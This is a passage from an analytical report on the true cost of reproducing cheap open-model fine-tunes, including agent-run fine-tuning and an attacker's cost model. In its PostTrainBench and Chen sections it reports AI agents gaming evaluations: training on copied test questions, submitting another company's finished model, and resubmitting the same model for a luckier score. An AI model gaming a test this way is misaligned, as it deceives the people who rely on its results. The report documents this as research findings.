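A low estimate of the staff time behind Alpaca is 300 hours, assuming that its five students worked half-time for three weeks, roughly the gap between LLaMA's launch and Alpaca's announcement, and that the faculty's time was negligible. A high estimate is about 1,700 hours, assuming that the students worked full-time for eight weeks and each faculty member gave four hours a week.

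The low wage here is $25 an hour, which assumes a stipend of $50,000 for 2,000 hours of work. The high wage is $150 an hour, the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced AI safety researchers for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Company salaries are roughly comparable. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year ($175 an hour) at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

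| Alpaca's staff time | At $25 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300 hours | $7,500 | $45,000 |
| 1,700 hours | $42,500 | $255,000 |

These amounts range from more than 12 to 425 times the headline cost, which is too wide a range to be much use as an estimate. But at the low wage, $600 pays for only 24 hours of work, or less than five hours per student. Nobody generates 52,000 examples, trains a model on them, compares 179 pairs of answers and writes it all up in that time, so staff time was almost certainly the project's largest cost.

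The gap is even larger for s1. At $25 an hour, its $20 would pay for 48 minutes of work, or about five minutes per author. The gap is smallest for GPT4All, whose team reported four days' work. If one person worked eight hours a day, that labour would come to $800, exactly what the team spent on GPUs.

A university can fairly say that it would have paid the students' stipends anyway, so their time added nothing to its spending. But the students could have spent that time on other work, and anyone who had to hire people for the job would have paid for every hour.

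### Why company payrolls are a poor guide

Large developers spend less on people than on computing. Epoch AI compiled the following figures from the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research computing | $142 million | $183 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Staff cost per dollar of research computing | $0.34 | $0.39 |
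| Staff share of all expenses | 15% | 23% |

The estimate for Anthropic is rougher because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. It puts research computing at $4.1 billion in 2025, and staff and all other expenses, except computing used to answer customers' requests, at $2.9 billion. Staff therefore cost at most 71 cents per dollar of research computing.

At 40 cents of labour per dollar of reported cost, Alpaca's $600 would imply $240 of labour, or less than ten hours at the low wage. The low estimate above is about 31 times that amount. The ratio fails because computing costs grow with the size of the run, while human work mostly doesn't. Someone has to write the training script, look at the outputs and find out why the job crashed, and these tasks don't take a thousand times longer on a thousand times as many GPUs.

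In a small project, staff time is expensive compared with GPU time. A 40-hour week at $25 an hour costs $1,000, which would rent 400 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, enough to repeat the final s1 run more than 50 times.

### Repeating Alpaca in a day

Taori and colleagues released their 52,000 examples, and the script that generated them, with the announcement. The same day, Willison found all the examples in a 21.7-megabyte file and gave readers a link for searching them in a browser. A day later, those readers would have had a second model to try.

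Eric J. Wang, whom The Stanford Daily identified as a Stanford graduate, made *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023). Its first files date from the day Stanford announced Alpaca and include the examples Stanford released. Just over 24 hours later, Wang uploaded the training script with the label "Ready to go".

Wang used low-rank adaptation, which needs much less memory than changing the whole model and was later used for Tina. The training took less than five hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, compared with 24 hours of A100 time for Stanford's run. Assuming an RTX 4090 rents for $1 an hour, the repeat cost at most $5 in computing, less than a hundredth of Alpaca's headline cost. The resulting model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that sold for $55.

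Wang's time was worth more than the computing. If Wang worked 12 of those 24 hours, that time was worth $300 at the low wage and $1,800 at the high one. But 12 hours is a small fraction of the 300 to 1,700 hours the first team may have needed.

It is harder to establish whether the copy was as good. On the project's page, Wang described its outputs as comparable to Alpaca's, even without any search for better settings. This was Wang's own judgement, but it is plausible because the recipe did not have to be followed exactly to get similar results. When members of the Alpaca team later trained a model on only 10,000 of the examples, it did about as well as the one trained on all of them.

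People also fine-tuned other base models on the data. The project page for *lora instruct*, which credits Wang's code as its inspiration, lists fine-tuning times on home graphics cards for RedPajama, another family of downloadable models. The three-billion-parameter version took 1 hour 44 minutes and the seven-billion-parameter version took 3 hours 10 minutes, about half of what the page had estimated.

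Bespoke Labs followed the Sky-T1 recipe within two weeks of its release, but changed the teacher model and the method for checking answers. Its much better score therefore doesn't confirm NovaSky's original score, though the work does suggest that the published account was complete enough for outsiders to build on.

### What a released recipe saves

Alpaca is the clearest case of a recipe that costs less to repeat than reported, because most of its $600 went on examples that later users could download. The reported costs of Sky-T1 and s1 covered only the final training run, which anyone repeating the recipe also has to do. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the average H100 rental price in October 2026, that run would cost about $416 for Sky-T1 and $19 for s1. These figures are slightly below the reported $450 and $20 only because GPUs are cheaper to rent.

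Most of the saving comes from costs that the headline figures left out. By the estimates in earlier sections, the s1 team's data and other training runs would have cost between about $1,500 and $3,900 at public prices. Someone with the 1,000 examples and the settings file can avoid those costs and spend $19 on a single run, about one eightieth of the lower estimate. An afternoon spent installing software and checking the result would add $100 at the low wage, more than five times the cost of the run.

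Vicuna is the exception because LMSYS did not release its training conversations. Buying similar ones would add an estimated $500 to $2,000 to the $300 headline cost.

### Handing the work to an agent

If most of the remaining cost is labour, the next question is whether software can do that labour. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Fine-tuning suits agents quite well because it consists mostly of writing scripts and waiting for scores.

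In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to raise a small base model's score on a test. Each agent had internet access and one H100 for up to ten hours, but no training script, examples or settings. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gave 28 tasks. Agents could not train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model. A second AI inspected their code, and an agent that broke these rules got the untrained model's score.

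In March 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent. The same base models, as tuned by their makers, averaged 51.1 per cent. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, gives newer results, including 36.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The best of these results came from a system, also called TrainExplorer, in which several agents running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 divide the work.

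| Per cent | Untrained | Opus 4.6, March | GPT-5.6 Sol, November | TrainExplorer system, November | Makers' versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
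| BFCL (using software tools) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **23.2** | **36.2** | **39.0** | **51.1** |

The best agents closed an average of 36 per cent of the gap between the untrained models and the makers' versions in March, and 72 per cent in November. The average gives the most weight to the tests where the makers' tuning had gained the fewest points.

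The March result was less impressive than it looks. Untrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format, and adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised their average to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily, just by training the models to follow instructions. The November scores are above that level.

The agents beat the makers on tool use, but they were tuning a model for one test at a time, while the makers' versions also have to chat, write and behave safely. The makers had also used far more computing, thousands of GPU-hours compared with the agents' ten. The results suggest that agents can now do narrow fine-tuning well when a program can score the result, but that they were still well behind on competition mathematics and writing.

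In one log, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to teach a Google model to program, starting with a training run on about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with only 38 per cent of the training done. The agent then cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7 per cent of the problems. It trained again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3 per cent. More than half of the agent's ten hours went on the discarded first run, which was much like the development runs of human teams.

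In other attempts, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max often stopped after half an hour to three hours without producing a usable model. More time might not have helped, since Opus 4.5's results stopped improving after about five hours, and agents with a 20-hour limit often stopped before the tenth hour.

Some agents cheated. Opus 4.6 had the best average and the most violations, 12 in 84 attempts. In one script it copied test questions and labelled them with their numbers. After its own attempts at training produced only garbage, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version of the model, with a comment in the code acknowledging the substitution.

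### Fees against wages

Renting the GPU for a ten-hour attempt costs up to about $30. Rank and colleagues list the agents' fees "per run", from under $35 for several OpenAI models to about $910 for Qwen3 Max. A run here apparently means all 28 tasks, because the fee for the logged attempt above was only $4.62. If so, the average fee was between about $1 and $33 per task, and an attempt cost at most about $63 including the GPU. Ten hours of a person's time would cost $250 at the low wage, not including the GPU.

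Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between agents and people. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. Each method got about half an hour of training on one H200, the successor to the H100. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so there was no teacher model to pay for.

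In all ten cases the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of them, the researchers had collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents passed the best human idea for each of these seven problems after 6.4 hours on average.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees, so five of them working for 6.4 hours cost about $128. A person who took the full eight hours to develop one idea cost $1,200. This comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their ideas repeatedly, while the people had to hand in an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

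Agents also add to the GPU bill by making repeated attempts. At half an hour each, the 150 attempts add up to 75 GPU-hours for a final run of half an hour. That is affordable when runs are short. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, several times the cost of renting the GPUs for training. If an agent needed 150 attempts at Sky-T1's 19-hour run, the GPUs would cost about $67,000 at NovaSky's price, and the agent's fees would be small by comparison.

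Fees of this size can already replace most of the wages for writing, running and adjusting training code, if someone has set a clear target. People still have to choose the target, build a test for it and check for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4 per cent of attempts. Usually the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. An hour of checking at the low wage costs about as much as the GPU for a ten-hour attempt.

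Inventing new methods is harder than repeating a published recipe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answered "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### The know-how that recipes leave out

A published recipe may not include everything its authors knew. An experienced researcher recognises when a run is going wrong, knows which settings are fragile and has a sense of which data to distrust. If someone else has to learn all this by trial and error, repeating the recipe costs more than the price of one run.

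Some evidence supports this worry. In a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that the open literature on post-training has "a lot of empty space" and that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still had to pay for experiments even though they copied from the leading companies. A small academic team got close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but took about seven months.

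Those are hard cases, though, because the original developers had withheld important details or the copier was trying to reach frontier performance. Alpaca's recipe was a short script and a data file, and Wang had a version working in a day.

Experiments with agents measure the value of know-how more cleanly, since researchers can add or remove it without changing anything else. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a set of tools with human training expertise built in. With these tools, GPT-5.4 averaged 26.9 per cent on PostTrainBench, against 19.0 with OpenAI's ordinary coding software, according to the comparison in *TrainExplorer*. However, the know-how needs a capable agent to use it, and smaller models did poorly at the task.

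The TrainExplorer system draws on a library of more than 300 papers and changes only one part of the training at a time, so that the cause of any improvement is clear. The researchers switched off each feature in turn, using the smallest base model. The average fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the library and to 34.2 without the one-change rule. When Chen and colleagues removed their agents' survey of earlier research, the improvement on flattery dropped from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent of what was possible, though they tried this only once.

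So know-how is valuable, but in these experiments people had already written it down, and an agent could pick it up for a few dollars in fees. Experts' knowledge beyond the literature helped much less. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well.

This evidence covers narrow goals with automatic scores, and know-how probably matters more when training has more stages. Even the agents in *PostTrainBench* stayed close to widely known methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only those using Claude models tried reinforcement learning. The recipes for Alpaca, Vicuna, Sky-T1 and s1 use only supervised fine-tuning, so these are among the easiest kinds of model to reproduce from a description. If a stranger still needed a full week to work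 out unpublished know-how, that would add $1,000 at the low wage, which is about 50 times the price of the s1 run and less than a seventh of the lowest estimate for the Alpaca team's time.

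## What the base model had already paid for

Anyone with the s1 team's data and settings can repeat its final training run for about $20, because the run starts from a model that Alibaba had already trained. Training the base model is by far the largest expense missing from the four headline costs, and published figures are enough to estimate it roughly.

### LLaMA at the fine-tunes' hourly rates

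LMSYS's comparison table lists the fine-tuned models' training costs in dollars but LLaMA's in GPU-hours, which makes them hard to compare. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), gives the exact counts of 82,432 A100-hours for the 7B model and 135,168 for the 13B model. Alpaca's final run took 24 A100-hours, and training its 7B base model took about 3,400 times as many. Vicuna-13B's final run took 192, and training its base model took about 700 times as many.

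Training LLaMA-7B would cost $343,000 at $4.17 per GPU-hour, the highest rate consistent with Stanford's figures for Alpaca. Training LLaMA-13B would cost $211,000 at the $1.56 per GPU-hour implied by Vicuna's spot price, and $704,000 at the on-demand rate of $5.21. Willison's figure of $82,000 for the 7B model works out to about $1 per GPU-hour.

The spot rate is too low for this job. Meta's largest LLaMA model needed 2,048 A100s for about three weeks, and a customer using spot machines could not count on keeping that many for that long. But a customer renting on that scale could probably negotiate well below the on-demand rate. A few hundred thousand dollars is a reasonable estimate for either of the smaller models.

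That covers only the final runs. The paper estimates that developing all four LLaMA models occupied 2,048 A100s for about five months, or about 7.5 million GPU-hours if they ran continuously. Its energy estimate implies about 6 million. The four final runs total 1.77 million, so the whole project used 3.4 to 4.2 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, close to the ratio of 3.2 for Olmo 3's pretraining. At $1.56 to $4.17 per GPU-hour, the project would cost between $9 million and $31 million. There is no single correct way to divide that sum among the four models.

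A better base model can make this omission larger without changing the reported cost. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 368,640 A100-hours for the 13B model, 2.7 times as many as its predecessor. If Vicuna's final run on the new model still took 192 GPU-hours, the ratio of pretraining to fine-tuning hours would rise from about 700 to about 1,900.

### Qwen2.5-32B, estimated from its size

Sky-T1 and s1 started from a much more expensive model. Without a published count of GPU-hours, the usual method is to estimate the number of arithmetic operations from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the rule as

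$$F \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, counting repeated passes. Each parameter needs about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights.

The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 32.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. That makes about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes

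$$\frac{3.5 \times 10^{24}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 3600} \approx 2.5 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

Epoch AI considers GPU utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent typical for large training runs. LLaMA's reported GPU-hours imply 43 to 51 per cent, so the assumption looks reasonable. Epoch AI's range implies that Qwen2.5-32B took roughly 2.0 to 3.3 million GPU-hours to train. At the $2.96 per GPU-hour that NovaSky used, that would cost between $5.8 million and $9.7 million.

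| | Alpaca | Vicuna-13B | Sky-T1 | s1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model, GPU-hours | 82,432 | 135,168 | about 2.5 million | about 2.5 million |
| Fine-tune's final run, GPU-hours | 24 | 192 | 152 | 7 |
| Ratio | 3,400 | 700 | 16,000 | 350,000 |
| Price of base model | $343,000 | $211,000 | $7.3 million | $7.3 million |

The prices use the $4.17 rate for Alpaca, the spot rate for Vicuna and NovaSky's rate for Sky-T1 and s1. The Qwen estimate prices the work as if Alibaba had used H100s, whatever hardware it actually used. It leaves out Alibaba's experiments and the further training that taught the model to follow instructions. If Alibaba's experiments were as extensive as Meta's for LLaMA, pretraining and experiments together would have cost between $20 million and $41 million, though this is little more than a guess.

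### What imitation changed

These ratios compare spending, which is a poor measure of ability. A cheap fine-tune could in principle add a lot to an expensive base model. Gudibande and colleagues tested whether this happens for chatbots like Alpaca and Vicuna by varying the base model and the amount of training data separately.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes training three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. The data included ShareGPT conversations, about 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. About 70 crowdworkers compared the trained models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's.

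Adding more data soon stopped raising the crowdworkers' ratings and did not raise scores on standard tests, while using a larger base model improved both. Tatsunori Hashimoto similarly told The Stanford Daily that the base model was Alpaca's bottleneck.

Further training changed LLaMA's style quickly. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time before this training and 81 per cent of the time after training on 150 million tokens. ChatGPT itself used a list 83 per cent of the time when given the same request again. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57 to 99 per cent within the first 20 million tokens. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and became less toxic.

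Knowledge did not improve in the same way. Gudibande and colleagues measured it with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. They trained some models on the broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and others on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. The last two rows below are from *LLaMA*, where Meta put solved examples in the prompt and did no further training.

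| Per cent correct on Natural Questions | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| Trained on broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Trained on 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |
| Base model with 5 examples in the prompt | 22 | 28 |
| Base model with 64 examples in the prompt | 26 | 32 |

ChatGPT scored 31 without examples. Gudibande and colleagues took the third row as a sign that imitation works well for a narrow task. The fourth row suggests a simpler explanation, because five examples in a prompt raised LLaMA's score as much as training on 6,000 did. The training probably taught the model little about the world, and seems mostly to have taught it what kind of answer the test required. The test setup may have differed slightly between the two papers, but their scores for the base models without examples agree to within half a point.

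The drop in the second row is also ambiguous. The test counts only exact matches, so a model trained to chat can lose marks on facts it has retained. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and this kind of test. They also cite a warning from OpenAI's John Schulman that training a model on facts it hasn't already learned can teach it to guess.

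Fine-tuning can raise scores on knowledge tests, though. *LLaMA* reports one brief experiment in which training on instructions raised the 65B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 63.4 to 68.9 per cent. But the base models differed by much more. The 7B model scored 35.1 per cent, while the 65B model, which took 12 times as many GPU-hours to train, scored 63.4 per cent.

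### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this view of fine-tuning the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that "alignment", the paper's term for the training that comes afterwards, only teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small dataset should be enough for alignment.

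"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. Meta's final training run for LLaMA-65B had taken just over a million A100-hours. The researchers wrote 200 of the examples and took most of the others from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned model, LIMA, with other models on 300 requests. They liked LIMA's answer at least as much as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as much as text-davinci-003's in 65 per cent.

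The most useful comparison was with a second LLaMA-65B that the team trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, which was trained on 1,000. Both models had the same base, so the difference came from the fine-tuning. LIMA could also hold a conversation even though its fine-tuning data contained none, and adding 30 written conversations made it much better at this.

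This is good evidence that a small dataset can teach a capable model how to answer, but weaker evidence about knowledge, because the main results are preference ratings, the kind of measure that had also made ChatGPT's imitators look so good. A test like this can't show whether longer or different fine-tuning would have taught the model something new.

### Large gains in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test for the hypothesis, because a model can't get the right answer through style alone. On AIME 2024, NovaSky scored the base model at 16.7 per cent and Muennighoff and colleagues scored the same model at 26.7 per cent, but both found that training on a few thousand examples or fewer added well over 20 points.

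Muennighoff and colleagues liken their explanation, that fine-tuning activates an existing ability, to the LIMA hypothesis. One of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that explanation. They had the base model answer each question up to 64 times and took its most common answer. If the model could already solve the problems and only made occasional mistakes, this should have brought its accuracy close to s1's, but it remained lower.

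But a majority vote finds only what the model does most often. If the base model uses a method in three of its 64 attempts, it has that ability, but the method still loses the vote. Long reasoning with frequent checking could easily be such a method. Akgül and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens the original model already ranked highly, which supports this reading. On balance, the mathematics results show that a small dataset can make a rare behaviour routine. In practice that can be as useful as a new ability, since few users would sample a model 64 times and check every answer.

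The gain also seems to depend on the base model, since NovaSky's smaller models improved only modestly. But the comparison is loose because the one published example used a different type of base model and a programming test.

### One set of methods on different base models

A more careful comparison came in 2026. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argued that nobody could settle the debate while words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" had no agreed meaning. They replaced them with a length. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with that model's help:

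$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $P$ the program and $\theta$ the model's weights. The program's length excludes the model's existing weights, just as someone who downloads the model doesn't pay for its training. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights such as a LoRA adapter, so its length can be used to compare fine-tuning with prompting. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

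Before any adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much larger programs did hardly any better.

The researchers then applied the same methods to different stages of the same model. They got at most 1.1 per cent on GSM8K when they started the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from random weights, and 67.6 per cent when they started from the pretrained weights. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 26.6 and 68.5 respectively. This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning depends on the training that came before it, because only the starting weights differed.

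Post-training mattered too. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a smaller open model, never got above 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, and it needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, to reach that score. The post-trained version reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved its score. Part of the difference may come from GSM8K's own training examples, which were in the post-trained model's training data. Even so, a gain of 24 points fits poorly with the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which later training adds only format.

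An earlier critique, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), counted as superficial only what a model could gain from retraining its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions for the next token. Reasoning tasks such as GSM8K needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied that this method gave neither short programs nor high scores, and that knowledge can be present in a form that the last layer can't reach on its own. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't refute the finding that learning to reason changes more of the model than learning a format does.

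Other critics had shown that performance often keeps improving as the fine-tuning dataset grows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues allow for this by claiming only that short programs reach high scores, without specifying how short or how high. This makes the hypothesis easier to measure but much harder to prove wrong.

A short program can still take a lot of work to find. The researchers counted the length of the finished program but not the search that produced it, which included trying many settings for every method. The 545 bytes and the $20 for s1 are both correct figures, but each covers only the last step of a longer process.

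### Whose cost it is

Any claim that a small team has matched a leading laboratory should include the base model's price. NovaSky's $450 is enough only for a team that already has Qwen2.5-32B. Without it, a team would first have to spend at least $5.8 million on one training run, and that run would have to succeed. Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a company with a better base model has a lead that imitators can't cheaply close, while a company that relies on its own fine-tuning data and somebody else's base model is easier to copy.

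Someone who only wants to modify an existing model pays nothing for pretraining. Meta gave this as a benefit of releasing its weights. *Llama 2* points out that other companies will not have to repeat the pretraining, and *LLaMA* makes a similar argument about carbon emissions. A downloader can keep using an old base model for free, but can catch up with a newer closed one only if somebody else pays for the next release.

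### The EU's one-third test

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model may take on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

None of the four university projects comes close to that. Vicuna-13B's final run used 0.14 per cent of the GPU-hours that went into training its base model, Alpaca's 0.03 per cent, Sky-T1's about 0.006 per cent and s1's about 0.0003 per cent. The test is based on computation, and these shares probably overstate it because small runs tend to use GPUs inefficiently. Alpaca's dataset, for example, has about 4.4 million tokens and LLaMA-7B was trained on a trillion, so each pass over the data needed only about 1/230,000 of the original operations.

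Professional post-training would usually fall below the threshold as well. Olmo 3's final runs for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning together took about 10 per cent as many GPU-hours as the final runs that produced its base models. Someone modifying Qwen2.5-32B would need about 820,000 H100-hours to cross the threshold, which would cost about $2.4 million at NovaSky's rate.

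The test is therefore a reasonable guide to who paid for most of a model's training, but not to how much a modification changed the model's behaviour. The s1 team nearly doubled its base model's AIME score with 7 GPU-hours of training, and could have repeated that run more than 100,000 times before reaching the limit.

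## What the omissions mean for an attacker's costs

An attacker, meaning someone who modifies released weights to cause harm, can start from the same base models as the university teams but would face different costs. Other people have already paid for some of what the headline figures leave out. The attacker must pay for the rest, and for a few things that students training a mathematics model don't need.

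### What an attacker inherits, skips and pays for

The largest omission costs an attacker nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download for free. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour.

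The other omissions depend on how closely the attacker follows somebody else's work.

| Omitted item | Repeating a recipe | Working in a new field |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | inherits | inherits |
| Published examples and code | inherits | inherits, but the examples may not help |
| First team's development runs | inherits the lessons | inherits some of the lessons |
| Ablations for a paper | skips | skips |
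| New examples | doesn't need | pays |
| Own failed runs | pays a little | pays |
| Skill and working time | pays a little | pays |
| Testing | pays a little | pays |
| Running the model | pays | pays |

Other teams can use a published settings file to benefit from what the first team learned from its failures, but the file is less useful the more their task differs from the original. Settings that suit 1,000 long mathematics solutions may not suit short answers on another subject.

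An attacker who only wants a working model can skip ablations, such as the s1 team's training run on 59,000 examples. Skipping them saves less in a new field, because researchers often use the same runs to find a result and to explain it.

Skill is harder to price. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts possible attackers by skill, money, time and other resources. It places changing a model's weights in the fourth of five skill tiers, above building software around a model. That seems right for someone who has to design the training, but too high for someone who runs a shared script or has an AI agent run it.

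### Costs that academics rarely face

A university team can usually buy answers from the best teacher model available, but an attacker may not be able to, because the company running a closed model can refuse requests or close the account. Closed models sometimes refuse even harmless requests. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a laboratory technique used in diagnosing infections, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

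Losing access to the closed models may not matter much, though. All the open-weight models in the same test answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best two 85 per cent. Claude Opus 5, a closed model that did answer, got 75 per cent. One question marked by one grader isn't enough to rank the models, but open-weight teachers no longer look obviously worse.

The molecular biologist is harder to do without. The models cost $4.59 for the whole test, but someone who already knew the subject graded the answers. A program can check the answer to a competition mathematics problem. In a field without such a check, an attacker who isn't an expert can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently, and so can't filter a teacher model's examples.

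*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines conversations from a 2025 trial in which novices used language models to help with laboratory work. The models had often given them wrong advice. Newer models were more accurate, so checking answers may become less of an obstacle, but a novice still can't tell which answers are wrong.

None of the four headline figures includes the cost of running the finished model. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. Renting one around the clock at $2.74 an hour costs about $66 a day, or nearly $2,000 a month, which is about 100 times the price of the final s1 run. A small model is much cheaper to run, and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes, which some home computers have. A public service costs more, and Taori and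 colleagues took down their Alpaca demo partly because of its hosting costs.

Secrecy adds to the cost because the cheapest way to run a large model is to share the hardware with other customers. In the molecular biology test, the open-weight models cost between 5 and 99 cents per report through a shared service. A month's rent for a private H100 would pay for between 2,000 and 39,000 of those reports. But a shared service normally offers the standard version of a model, and its operator may be able to see the requests. An H100 costs $25,000 to buy according to TechSpot and $40,000 according to Zhang, which equals 13 to 20 months of continuous rental.

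### Three cases

The formula adds the costs of training runs, examples from a teacher model, working time and evaluation. The three cases below apply it to harmless or abstract goals, with time priced at $25 to $150 an hour. Evaluation costs 20 to 80 per cent as much as training, and the upper end is close to the ratio in the code-completion project.

In this scenario, an attacker repeats a published recipe to get a mathematics model like s1 or Sky-T1. The low estimate is based on one s1 run and four hours of work. The high estimate is based on three Sky-T1 runs, two of which fail, and 16 hours of work.

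Suppose someone adapts a recipe to pipe organ repair, a field with no public dataset. The final run costs $50 to $400, and the project needs the equivalent of 6 to 14 such runs, about the range between Moshi's text model and supervised fine-tuning for Olmo 3. In the low estimate, the teacher model generates 2,000 examples of 4,000 tokens each at $2 per million tokens, and half are usable. The work takes 100 hours, including 20 from an organ builder.

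In the high estimate, the teacher model generates 100,000 examples of the same length at $10 per million tokens, and only a tenth are usable. The organ builder spends 500 hours checking those 10,000 at three minutes each. The technical work takes another 400 hours.

**Devising a new method.** The goal is something that no published recipe achieves. The final run costs $1,000 to $50,000, and the whole project needs as much compute as 25 to 40 final runs, the ratios for Moshi overall and for its main speech model. The teacher model generates between 40,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each and a million examples of 10,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens. The work takes two people three months in the low estimate and six people a year in the high one.

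| | Published recipe | New field | New method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training runs | $19 to $1,250 | $300 to $5,600 | $25,000 to $2 million |
| Teacher's examples | $0 | $16 to $4,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Working time | $100 to $2,400 | $2,500 to $135,000 | $25,000 to $1.8 million |
| Evaluation | $4 to $1,000 | $60 to $4,480 | $5,000 to $1.6 million |
| **Total** | **$123 to $4,650** | **$2,876 to $149,080** | **$56,000 to $5.45 million** |
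| Total without working time | $23 to $2,250 | $376 to $14,080 | $31,000 to $3.65 million |

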